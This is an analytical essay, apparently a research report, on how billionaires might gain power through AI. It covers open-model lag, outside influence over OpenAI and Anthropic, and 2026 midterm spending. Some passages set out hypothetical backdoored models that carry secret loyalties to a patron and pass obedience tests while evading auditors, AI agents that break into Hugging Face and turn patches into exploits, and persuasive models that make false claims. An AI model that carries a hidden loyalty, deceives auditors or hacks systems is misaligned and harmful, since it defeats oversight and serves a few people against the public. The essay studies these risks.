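If AI speeds up its own development, Forethought's worry about those who are a year behind could apply even to those who are four months behind. A four-month lag sounds short now because AI has been improving at a pace that people can follow.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives reasons to expect such a speed-up. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year because it depends on the number of human researchers. The amount of thinking done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount done by humans. This makes little difference while AI contributes little to research, but once AI's contribution rivals that of people, total research effort should start to grow at roughly the AI rate. The paper concludes that a hundred years of technological progress would probably take less than ten.

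If AI progress were ten times faster, a four-month lag would equal forty months of progress at today's pace, and an eight-point gap on Epoch's index would become eighty points. Only 32 points separate GPT-4, released in March 2023, from GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Nobody knows whether the index would mean much across so large a gap, but the billionaire's agents could be as outdated compared with a lab's best system as the original GPT-4 is compared with current models.

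The measured lag can hide a gap of this kind. yaroslavvb (2026) points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, that a lag in months is the time since a closed model first reached the open model's level, not the distance to the best closed model. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. If progress accelerated, the lag in months could stay the same while the gap in scores kept growing.

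The lag in months might grow too. Some developers have improved their models by distilling better ones, as Musk admitted xAI had done. A lab whose AI was rapidly improving itself would have good reason to stop selling access, and other developers could then no longer distill its models. Followers also have fewer chips to run their own automated researchers.

But the followers' models would eventually become good enough to speed up research too. If they followed the same path four months behind, the gap would be widest while the leader was accelerating and would shrink once the leader ran into limits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts uneven progress, fast in mathematics and computer science and slower in fields that need expensive or lengthy experiments. A lab might therefore have far better software than the billionaire for several months, but not enough time to use it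 to build factories or weapons. Whether he could catch up would depend on what the lab's leaders, or a government that controlled them, did in the meantime.

### A short lag and opponents with the same models

The usual reply is that the leading labs have so far not pulled away, though people have long expected them to. Epoch put the average lag of open-weight models at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue.

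This record is good evidence about the next year or so if development continues in roughly the same way. It is much weaker evidence about a period in which AI does most AI research, because no lab has been through one yet. Those who expect the gap to widen also expect the lag to stay short until shortly before the labs pull away, so the figures up to 2026 don't show which view is right.

If the lag stays short, the billionaire's opponents can download the same models for defence. For example, in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can then stop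 millions. Papadatos, a critic of the open release of dangerous capabilities, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a criminal gang can.

A test by Epoch supports the critic on speed. In October 2026, its researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned fixes for six releases into working attacks, at about $1,000 each.

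Political opponents may be slow in a similar way. A ministry can take years to approve new software, and a court or newspaper may have no one who knows how to run a model. Even if the billionaire is months behind the labs, he might be years ahead of the institutions that are supposed to restrain him. Faster AI progress would make this worse, since each month of delay would leave a ministry further behind.

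Many of the billionaire's opponents would also have less money to run the same model. At the price in the 39,000-agent example, a newspaper spending $1 million a year could keep 39 agents working. A government or another billionaire could afford as many agents as he could, so his advantage would be greatest in a country where the state was poor and nobody else was nearly as rich.

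## Outside influence over a lab: OpenAI's donors, board and investors

A billionaire who does not want to run models that trail the frontier could try to influence a frontier lab instead. Such attempts are best documented at OpenAI. Since 2015, donors, directors and investors who did not manage the company have tried to steer it with money, votes, computing power and lawsuits, and Musk's litigation has made many of their private messages public.

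### Musk as a donor

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. A nonprofit has no owners, so Musk got no shares for his money, though he had a vote as a board member. He gave about $38 million in quarterly donations and office rent, far less than the $1 billion he first promised, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He was still the largest donor. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in his notes in November 2017 that Musk had complained that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash.

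OpenAI published those notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which also says that Musk asked OpenAI early in 2017 to send a team to help fix Autopilot, the driving software of his car company, Tesla. Several leading researchers spent significant time on it, and Tesla then hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI wrote this account while Musk was suing it, so it had reason to pick details that made him look bad. If the account is right, though, a donor got scarce research labour that he had no formal claim to.

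Musk did not get control of OpenAI. By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing, and they discussed setting up a for-profit company with him. Emails released by OpenAI (2024) show that he wanted to appoint four directors, while the other three founders would hold three seats, so that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He added that this would change quickly, as the board grew to perhaps sixteen members and his share of the votes fell to 25%. He also wanted a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* reports that he told the jury in 2026 his majority would have been temporary. OpenAI says that when the founders raised succession, he talked about his children controlling AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual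 work as well as people).

Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, turned Musk down in September 2017. They wrote that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended at the time. Musk had argued that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They replied that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI, so a threat to leave would no longer restrain him.

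Musk answered nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. OpenAI says he had withheld money during the talks and that Reid Hoffman, another rich donor, covered the shortfall. Musk's liaison, Shivon Zilis, then passed on a request for two more board seats and a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, but they never agreed. Musk also proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla, with a budget of $1 billion, but the staff did not want to work there. He left the board in February 2018. Altman testified that his departure raised the morale of employees who disliked his "hardcore" approach, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

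Musk's money gave him leverage only while OpenAI had no other source of funds. In December 2018 he told the founders to raise billions a year immediately "or forget it". OpenAI set up a for-profit arm the following March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

### The bid and the lawsuit

In February 2025 Musk led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The board unanimously refused four days later. The failed bid shows how hard it is to buy a lab whose board does not want to sell, but it is weaker evidence about outsiders than his earlier efforts because by then he owned a competing lab, xAI.

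In an ordinary hostile takeover, the bidder buys shares directly from shareholders and uses the votes to replace the board. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors, so Musk could only ask the directors to accept his bid.

The offer may still have affected OpenAI's plans. OpenAI wanted to restructure and end the nonprofit's control of the business, and charity law required that the nonprofit receive a fair price. An offer of $97.4 billion made a much lower figure hard to defend. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The attorneys general supervise charities in those states and could have gone to court to block the plan. Former employees and campaign groups had also opposed it, so nobody can say how much Musk influenced the decision.

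In a lawsuit filed in 2024, Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. He sought Altman's removal from the board and $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft. On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge said substantial evidence supported the finding (The Daily Record, 2026, *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*).

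The case continued over Musk's claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had restrained competition, and over OpenAI's counterclaims against him. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports that the judge appointed a mediator in July. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), Musk's remaining claims include an allegation that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted OpenAI's investors from funding its competitors. If he is right, a successful lab can impose conditions on the people who finance it. The judge has expressed doubt about the competition claims because AI companies compete so fiercely.

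The suit did let Musk put public pressure on Altman. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes and used testimony from former OpenAI leaders to attack Altman's honesty. A victory might have removed Altman from the board, but it would not have put Musk in charge of OpenAI.

### The directors who dismissed Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's six-member board had full legal control of OpenAI, including the for-profit arm. On 17 November four of its members dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. The four were Sutskever and three people who did not work for OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

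In their public statement, the directors accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. In 2024 Toner said that Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given inaccurate information about safety procedures. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that criticised OpenAI. Sutskever later testified that he had prepared a 52-page memo for the outside directors, in which he accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Altman told the court in 2026 that he had not tried to deceive the board. A law firm that the next board hired concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion after a breakdown of trust, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

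Some of OpenAI's investors blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members think preventing an AI catastrophe is among the most valuable things anyone can do. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to the movement, and McCauley sat on the board of one of its main charities. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, less than Musk gave, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, had joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Toner joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left.

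This is good evidence that a movement with money can place sympathetic people on a lab's board, but much weaker evidence that the movement dismissed Altman. Toner and McCauley had two of the six votes and needed those of Sutskever and D'Angelo, who had no comparable ties. Emmett Shear, whom the board chose as interim chief executive, said that the board had not dismissed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety, and the law firm agreed. The directors' beliefs may have had more effect on how much damage to the company they would accept than on the decision to dismiss him. Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives that even the destruction of the company could be consistent with its mission, a view that a director concerned mainly with the share price would be very unlikely to hold.

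### How staff and Microsoft reversed the decision

Altman was back within five days. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. OpenAI had warned investors in its for-profit arm to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", according to a trial document quoted by Courthouse News. Investors could threaten to sue, but the directors' legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission.

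Microsoft had data centres, a licence to OpenAI's technology, and the cash to pay OpenAI's researchers. After the directors chose Shear instead of reinstating Altman, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter in which they threatened to follow them unless the board resigned.

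Employees who resign together normally stand to lose a lot, but Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk, since the staff could have continued much the same work on the same company's computers. Staying under the old board could have lost them money. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead without Altman. Some of those who signed may have been bluffing or following their colleagues, but the directors could not safely assume so.

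The directors gave way late on 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about his conditions for returning, which included vetting the new board with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. Microsoft had gained a say in choosing the directors, although it had no vote on the board.

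The directors might have won if they had explained their reasons at once, found a successor whom the staff respected, and talked to Microsoft first. But the episode is a poor guide to a fully automated lab, because the directors still depended on employees who could refuse to work for them. If AI systems had been doing most of OpenAI's research, 700 resignations would have mattered much less, and the outcome would have depended on who could give the systems orders, which might have been the board, Altman, or Microsoft as the owner of the computers.

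### FTX's shares in Anthropic

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of effective altruism's biggest donors. In 2022 FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, most of the money the lab raised in that funding round. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said he had noticed warning signs about Bankman-Fried and had therefore given him non-voting shares and kept him off the board.

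FTX collapsed that November, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The people managing FTX's bankruptcy sold its stake of about 8% in Anthropic in 2024 for roughly $1.3 billion. Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, so FTX could not sell freely to the highest bidder. Losing its biggest backer did not leave Anthropic short of money for long, as Amazon promised it up to $4 billion less than a year after the collapse.

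Effective altruism had more lasting connections to Anthropic through early investors, employees and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with the right to choose a majority of Anthropic's directors. The trustees own no shares in the company. The first five, announced in 2023, included Zach Robinson, who then ran one of the movement's main American charities. The trustees could matter a great deal in a dispute, but they act as individuals, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without their consent. Trustees who used their power to remove a popular chief executive would also risk a revolt like the one OpenAI's directors faced.

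### What gave control

| Outsider | Money | Votes and seats | Computing power | Public pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2015–18 | About $38 million | One board seat | None | Little | Some favours, but no control |
| Musk, 2025–26 | $97.4 billion offered | None | None | Heavy | Board refused; jury found that he sued too late |
| OpenAI's outside directors, 2023 | None | Three of six seats | None | Little, as they barely explained themselves | Dismissed Altman, then lost |
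| Microsoft, 2023 | About $13 billion | None | OpenAI's main supplier | A public job offer to staff | Helped restore Altman and influenced the new board |
| FTX, 2022 | $500 million | Shares without votes | None | None | No known influence |

Board votes were the only resource that let anyone dismiss Altman directly, but they did not keep him out once the staff could leave for Microsoft. Microsoft could offer them that alternative because it had computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. It also needed the staff to side with Altman, because few would have accepted its offer if they had backed the board.

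Microsoft is a giant company with its own AI researchers, so an ordinary billionaire could not easily repeat what it did. There is also no public evidence that any of these outsiders changed whom a model obeys. Choosing a lab's chief executive gives some indirect influence over whom its models obey, but an outsider who wanted a model to serve him personally would need someone inside the lab to arrange it.

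### What a patron and an insider could trade

A patron could offer an insider cash, favourable coverage from newspapers or television channels, and physical assets such as power stations and data centres. He could also offer political cover, since someone who has funded politicians' campaigns may be able to delay an investigation or speed up a permit (see the case of technology money in the 2026 midterms).

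In return, the insider could offer access to the lab's AI, including systems that *AI Behind Closed Doors* expects labs may never release. An executive could use such a system on the patron's behalf, so the patron wouldn't need an account that someone could revoke. The system might plan the patron's campaigns, find weaknesses in a rival's business, or identify assets that were about to become valuable.

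A more ambitious patron could have a secret loyalty built into the model, so that it obeyed him when he identified himself in an agreed way. The lab would then sell the model to ministries, armies and companies through its normal business. Davidson told AXRP that if 10% of an army's AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter, and the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough.

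Such a bargain would give an outsider a say over a model's training and a place for the model inside the state, both of which he otherwise lacks. There is no public evidence that anyone has made one. The bargain would also require an insider who faces unusually little scrutiny. The chief executive in Forethought's scenario, who has already replaced his engineers with obedient AI, is one example, but he would have the least need of a patron.

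### Why the insider might break his word

Economists and political scientists call it a commitment problem when someone would benefit from making a promise now and breaking it later, and nobody can force him to keep it. The patron and the insider have a severe commitment problem because no court would enforce an agreement to subvert a country's AI systems.

Suppose the insider and the patron agree to share equally in a prize worth 100 units to the insider. If the insider cheats, he also keeps the patron's 50. He has a selfish reason to keep his word only while the help he still expects from the patron is worth more than 50 to him. Money already paid does not count, because he has it either way. As the AI improves, it can do more of what the patron used to provide, such as earning money and writing propaganda, so the patron's future help becomes less valuable. Forethought warns that a successful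 coup leader could replace even his closest allies with loyal AI systems, and a patron would be one of those allies.

Brockman and Sutskever faced a lawful version of this problem in 2017, with the roles reversed. Musk wanted control first and promised to dilute it later. They doubted he would keep the promise once the company was close to AGI and no longer needed them. A patron who pays before the AI exists takes a similar risk that the insider won't keep his promise.

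The patron also cannot easily check what he has bought. He could ask for a demonstration in which the model obeys him, but a model loyal to the insider could pass the same test if it had been instructed to obey him for now. He would need his own experts to examine the training data, the code and the finished model. Even they might miss a hidden loyalty, since an insider who could deceive the lab's auditors could probably deceive them too. The lab will also replace the model within months, and the patron would have to trust the insider again with each new model.

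The commitment problem should make careful patrons reluctant, but some will misjudge their partners. In 1999 the businessman Boris Berezovsky used his influence over Russia's main television channel to help Vladimir Putin win power. Within about a year of Putin's election as president, Berezovsky had fled the country and lost his influence over the channel. His misjudgment did not protect Russians from Putin, and a patron whose insider betrays him may likewise have funded someone else's rise to dominance.

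### What could hold them together

The patron could pay in stages, so that the insider always had something to lose by cheating. This works poorly if both know which payment will be the last. After that payment the insider has no reason to stay loyal, so a careful patron would not make it. The payment before it then becomes the last, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier payment. People in ordinary business avoid this problem when they expect to keep dealing with each other indefinitely. But a lab insider would probably know before his patron when the AI had become good enough to manage without him.

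The patron would have more leverage if he supplied assets that the insider could not replace. Even very capable AI would need time to build power stations, factories or a satellite network like SpaceX's (see the case of Starlink and Starshield), and the patron could withhold their use at any point. Microsoft's data centres gave it this kind of leverage over OpenAI, and made it very hard for the board to ignore in 2023. This leverage weakened as OpenAI looked for other suppliers. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's computing in January 2025, and its right of first refusal on new capacity that October. An insider who planned to betray his patron would have the same reason to find alternatives, and might use the AI to hack the patron's equipment instead of replacing it.

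Each partner could also keep evidence of the other's crimes. The evidence would deter betrayal while courts and police still worked, but would be of little use once one partner controlled the state. Or the patron could insist on placing his own engineers in the lab, with authority over part of the training. They could help him verify the loyalty, but they would enlarge the conspiracy and might prefer to work for the insider.

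A funder's most credible threat may be to take their money to a competitor. Musk did something like this when he founded xAI in 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI's board. With his own lab, he no longer had to wonder whose interests its leaders would serve, but few other funders could afford to start one.

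## Technology money in the 2026 US midterms

People who don't control an AI lab and can't afford to build one can still try to choose the politicians who regulate AI labs. The US midterms, held halfway through a president's term, decide every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Musk and other technology donors put more than $600 million into the 2026 midterms, and the largest sums went to candidates who lost.

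### Who spent what

US law limits how much a person can give to a candidate's campaign, but not how much they can give to a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on an election if it doesn't coordinate with the candidate. Super PACs report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Many work alongside nonprofits that can keep their donors secret, so totals based on FEC records are usually too low.

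Musk gave far more than anyone else. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) puts his donations at $445.6 million up to 14 October, the last date the filings then covered. *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a later Bloomberg count of $486 million, which includes $41 million from the final days of the campaign. *Elon Musk spent nearly $500 million on the midterms and lost big-time* (Bonk, 2026) puts his fortune at about $898 billion, so $486 million was about the same share of his wealth as $54 is for someone with $100,000.

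About $212 million of the money supported Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas. He lost to the Democrat James Talarico by 55.1% to 43%, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk spent $474 million to keep Congress Republican* (2026). America PAC, the super PAC Musk founded, spent nearly $87 million on 44 congressional races. Of that spending, 93% went to races Republicans lost, according to a CNBC analysis of FEC filings cited in IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's $445 Million Midterm Bet Backfires as Democrats Sweep Texas* (2026). Democrats took both chambers of Congress, helped by rising prices, a war with Iran and President Trump's unpopularity.

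Although Musk owned a lab by then, he did not need it to make these donations, and anyone equally rich could have made them.

Two networks of super PACs focused on AI. Leading the Future wants a single, light set of national rules to replace state AI laws. Its backers include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules and has received money from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. When NDTV Profit reported both networks' results shortly after the election, two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

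| Donor or network | Main backers | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Himself | $486 million given | Lost the Texas Senate race; Republicans lost both chambers |
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman | At least $54 million spent | 41 of 48 candidates won |
| Public First | Amodei and other supporters of AI safety | More than $63 million spent, by its own count | 10 of 17 candidates won |

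Leading the Future's main committee told the FEC that it had paid out $52.16 million by 14 October, but Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026) points out that $47 million of this went to other committees. Those committees then bought advertising, so adding their spending to the transfers would count the same money twice.

Anthropic's contribution is also hard to classify. The company gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the Public First network, on condition that none of it be spent on elections. That was half of what the nonprofit had raised, according to Scripps News. The condition may have made little difference, since the nonprofit could use Anthropic's money for its other work and save more of its remaining donations for campaigns.

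### Rival donors in the same race

Lab insiders and outsiders gave to the same network of funds. Andreessen and Horowitz own stakes in many AI companies but do not decide what a lab trains, while Brockman helps run OpenAI. Their money bought the same advertisements at the same prices, so Brockman's position gave him no obvious advantage as a donor. It may even have been a handicap, since he withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected to the network's part in a New York primary.

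That primary, in June, was for a House seat in Manhattan. One of the Democrats, Alex Bores, had written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future made him its first target and spent about $8 million against him. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit, though HR NEWS (2026) puts the figure at $13.2 million based on FEC records. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, with 35% to Lasher's 39.1% when 85% of the votes had been counted.

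The advertisements against Bores attacked him less for his law than for having worked at Palantir, which supplies software to the US immigration enforcement agency (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026). Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of its work for the agency, and that one of the company's founders had donated to Leading the Future.

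Leading the Future could claim a victory, but it is doubtful how much its money contributed. Public First spent more and lost. Lasher also had the support of New York's governor and the retiring congressman, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him campaign as an enemy of the AI industry.

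The RAISE Act remained law after Bores's defeat. In November Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote other state AI laws, won seats in the House with Public First's help. Leading the Future may have cared less about defeating Bores than about frightening other legislators. In 2024 Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, had spent $10 million opposing Katie Porter's Senate campaign in California, and lobbyists say that politicians remembered it. The effect of such a threat is hard to measure because nobody can count the bills that legislators were too nervous to propose.

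Leading the Future's money was less successful in South Carolina, where the Republican senator Darline Graham was defending a seat in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The race was the AI groups' largest bet of the general election, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. As Graham's position worsened, Leading the Future's Republican arm and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. She won 46.5% of the vote and lost to Annie Andrews, who had promised more protection for children online.

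Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you". In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But Democrats also took Senate seats from Republicans in Iowa, Kansas and Ohio that night, so Graham might have lost regardless of her donors' views on AI.

### Why win rates mislead

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 85% of the time, and those backed by Public First won 59%. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were going to win anyway, so the difference doesn't show that it spent its money better.

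If a donor supports 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 30% chance, the donor can expect about 42 of the 48 to win even if the money has no effect. Leading the Future's 41 wins would therefore be unremarkable even if its spending had changed nothing. Measuring the effect of the money requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, and the best available substitute is how experts rated each race before the spending began.

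Those ratings suggest that the AI groups avoided risk. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries by late October, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the candidates Leading the Future supported in competitive races lost.

Counting races also gives a small sum spent on a likely winner the same weight as a large sum spent on a riskier candidate. In *Election results*, White tracks super PAC money from AI and cryptocurrency donors. In the primaries for 88 congressional seats, the super PACs got the result they wanted in 80, or 91%. But only 72% of the money was spent on the winning side, because some of the largest sums went to losing campaigns.

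A donor may support a candidate who is already likely to win in order to have a grateful politician in office. Leading the Future tailored its advertisements to each party's voters and often did not mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 of these groups' online video campaigns. An advertisement in Utah praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior".

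However, politicians do not always agree with the donors who support them, and once they have won, they can ignore those donors without losing the benefit of the advertising. After winning, McAdams called for federal guardrails on AI and warned that the technology could "destroy our kids". Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed the kind of state regulation that its funders oppose.

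### Why primaries are cheaper to move

Most voters in a general election choose a party, and few change sides because of an advertisement. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) and estimated that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose. Campaign contact works better in primaries, where the candidates all belong to the same party and voters may know little about them.

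Fewer people also vote in primaries. In a primary with 100,000 voters, a candidate trailing by four points can tie if 2,000 of the leader's voters switch to him. Paxton trailed by 12 points. With eight million Texans voting, roughly the turnout in the 2018 midterms, he would have needed more than 480,000 of them to switch.

In a district that one party always wins, the primary effectively chooses the member of Congress. A donor can therefore influence who holds the seat by spending on a much smaller contest. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries because it thought it could do more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch.

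Candidates backed by large donations can still lose primaries. Musk gave $10 million to a super PAC supporting Nate Morris in Kentucky's Republican Senate primary, but Andy Barr won the nomination.

### Would AI make the money go further?

Political money mostly pays for canvassers, consultants and advertising. AI could replace some of the canvassers and consultants, and experiments suggest it can already persuade better than they do.

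Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is more impressive because donating costs people money, while anyone can tell a researcher that an argument changed their mind. The study, by researchers at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, was a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed.

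A larger experiment by many of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), examined what makes AI models persuasive. It tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and the researchers compared participants' opinions after the conversation with those of a control group. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and those claims were more often false.

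In the same study, a small open-weight model trained for persuasion performed about as well as GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. A billionaire could therefore campaign in this way without a frontier model or a provider's consent.

The AI would cost very little to run. At the price Mistral charges for its largest model, a conversation in which the AI reads 10,000 tokens and writes 2,000 costs about one cent, so a hundred million of them would cost just over $1 million.

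People in an experiment have agreed to take part, whereas voters can ignore a chatbot or close the window. Taking this into account, Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025) that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 by ordinary campaigning. Nearly all the chatbot's cost would come from getting people to talk to it, and the researchers thought ordinary campaigns were much easier to expand.

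Such averages are also a poor guide to the effect of very large budgets. At $100 a voter, Musk's $212 million would have won Paxton more than two million votes, which is hard to believe in a state where perhaps eight million people voted. A campaign presumably wins the easiest votes first and pays more for each one after that. Its opponents are spending too. Total advertising in the Texas race passed $500 million, and Reid Hoffman, another early donor to OpenAI, put $16.5 million behind Talarico.

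Suppose, generously, that one in twenty people who talked to an AI would switch from the leading candidate to the one behind. Bores needed about 2% of all voters to switch, so the AI would have had to reach about 40% of them. Paxton needed 6%, so even talking to every voter in Texas would not have been enough. Voters would also have to stay persuaded until election day, and the other side would be running its own AI.

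Cheap AI persuasion could even reduce the advantage of being rich. A candidate with $1 million could afford as many conversations as voters were willing to have, so a billionaire's extra money would not buy any more. Voters' attention would still be scarce, and the owners of the chatbots and social networks they already use are best placed to get it. Lab leaders would then have an advantage that would be expensive for an outsider to match.

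An outsider using AI is most dangerous in a close primary or a small country, especially if opponents don't yet have comparable tools. The danger would also grow if AI could keep people's trust for months, as a friend or adviser does. Most experiments test only short conversations, so they don't show whether it can.

### From influence to dominance

Donors can influence policy without winning many elections. Rogelberg (2026), in *'He basically gets to steer a political party'*, quotes a specialist in political spending saying that donors also set the agenda. In Texas, the Republicans depended on America PAC's field campaign to get their supporters to vote. A party that relies on one donor to turn out its voters will find it hard to defy him, even after a defeat.

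Musk's earlier spending probably did more for him. He spent about $290 million in 2024, mostly to help Trump return to the presidency, and then led DOGE, the administration's drive to cut federal spending. A study by the Democracy Defenders Fund, a campaign group, found that his companies won $6 billion in government contracts while he led DOGE and another $10 billion after he left (Drudge Retort's *US Oligarchs Enriched by DJT Face Scrutiny in New Congress*). SpaceX might have won much of this business anyway, since the government has few other ways to launch satellites. But the episode suggests that donors gain most from allies who already control part of the state.

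This kind of influence still falls short of dominance. Musk's position in government depended on Trump, with whom he quarrelled publicly in June 2025. His side then lost Congress despite his record donations. Donors' election victories can also be short-lived. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million to help unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who was sceptical of cryptocurrency, but Brown won the state's other Senate seat two years later. Voters, rival billionaires and independent courts make it hard for American donors to entrench their power, whereas Bidzina Ivanishvili faced much weaker opposition in Georgia.

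The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so in early December its members could only announce plans. According to Fakti.bg's *Musk Spent $474 Million but Lost Key Battles* (2026), Democrats intend to investigate Musk's work at DOGE, his companies' contracts and his possible conflicts of interest, and some want him to testify under oath. Senator Ed Markey suggested that technology executives would receive many subpoenas. In November, White House and Justice Department lawyers wrote to leading Democrats, warning that they could face scrutiny, and perhaps criminal charges, for investigating some of Trump's donors. If such threats worked, the donors would be safer from Congress but more dependent on the president.

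The Democratic Party has also proposed a rule for its 2028 presidential primary. To join the official debates, candidates would have to promise to denounce certain ads by super PACs and similar groups. The party cannot stop those groups from running the ads, and Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028.

Strict AI laws remain unlikely for now. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and the Democrats will have fewer than that. Trump can also veto whatever passes. A donor who wants to prevent regulation therefore needs the support of only 41 senators or the president, which is much easier to get than a majority for a law that favours him. Blocking a law would protect Andreessen and Horowitz's investments, but it would also leave lab leaders freer to build and use systems that could make them more powerful than their political allies.

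## A billionaire who came to dominate a state: Bidzina Ivanishvili in Georgia

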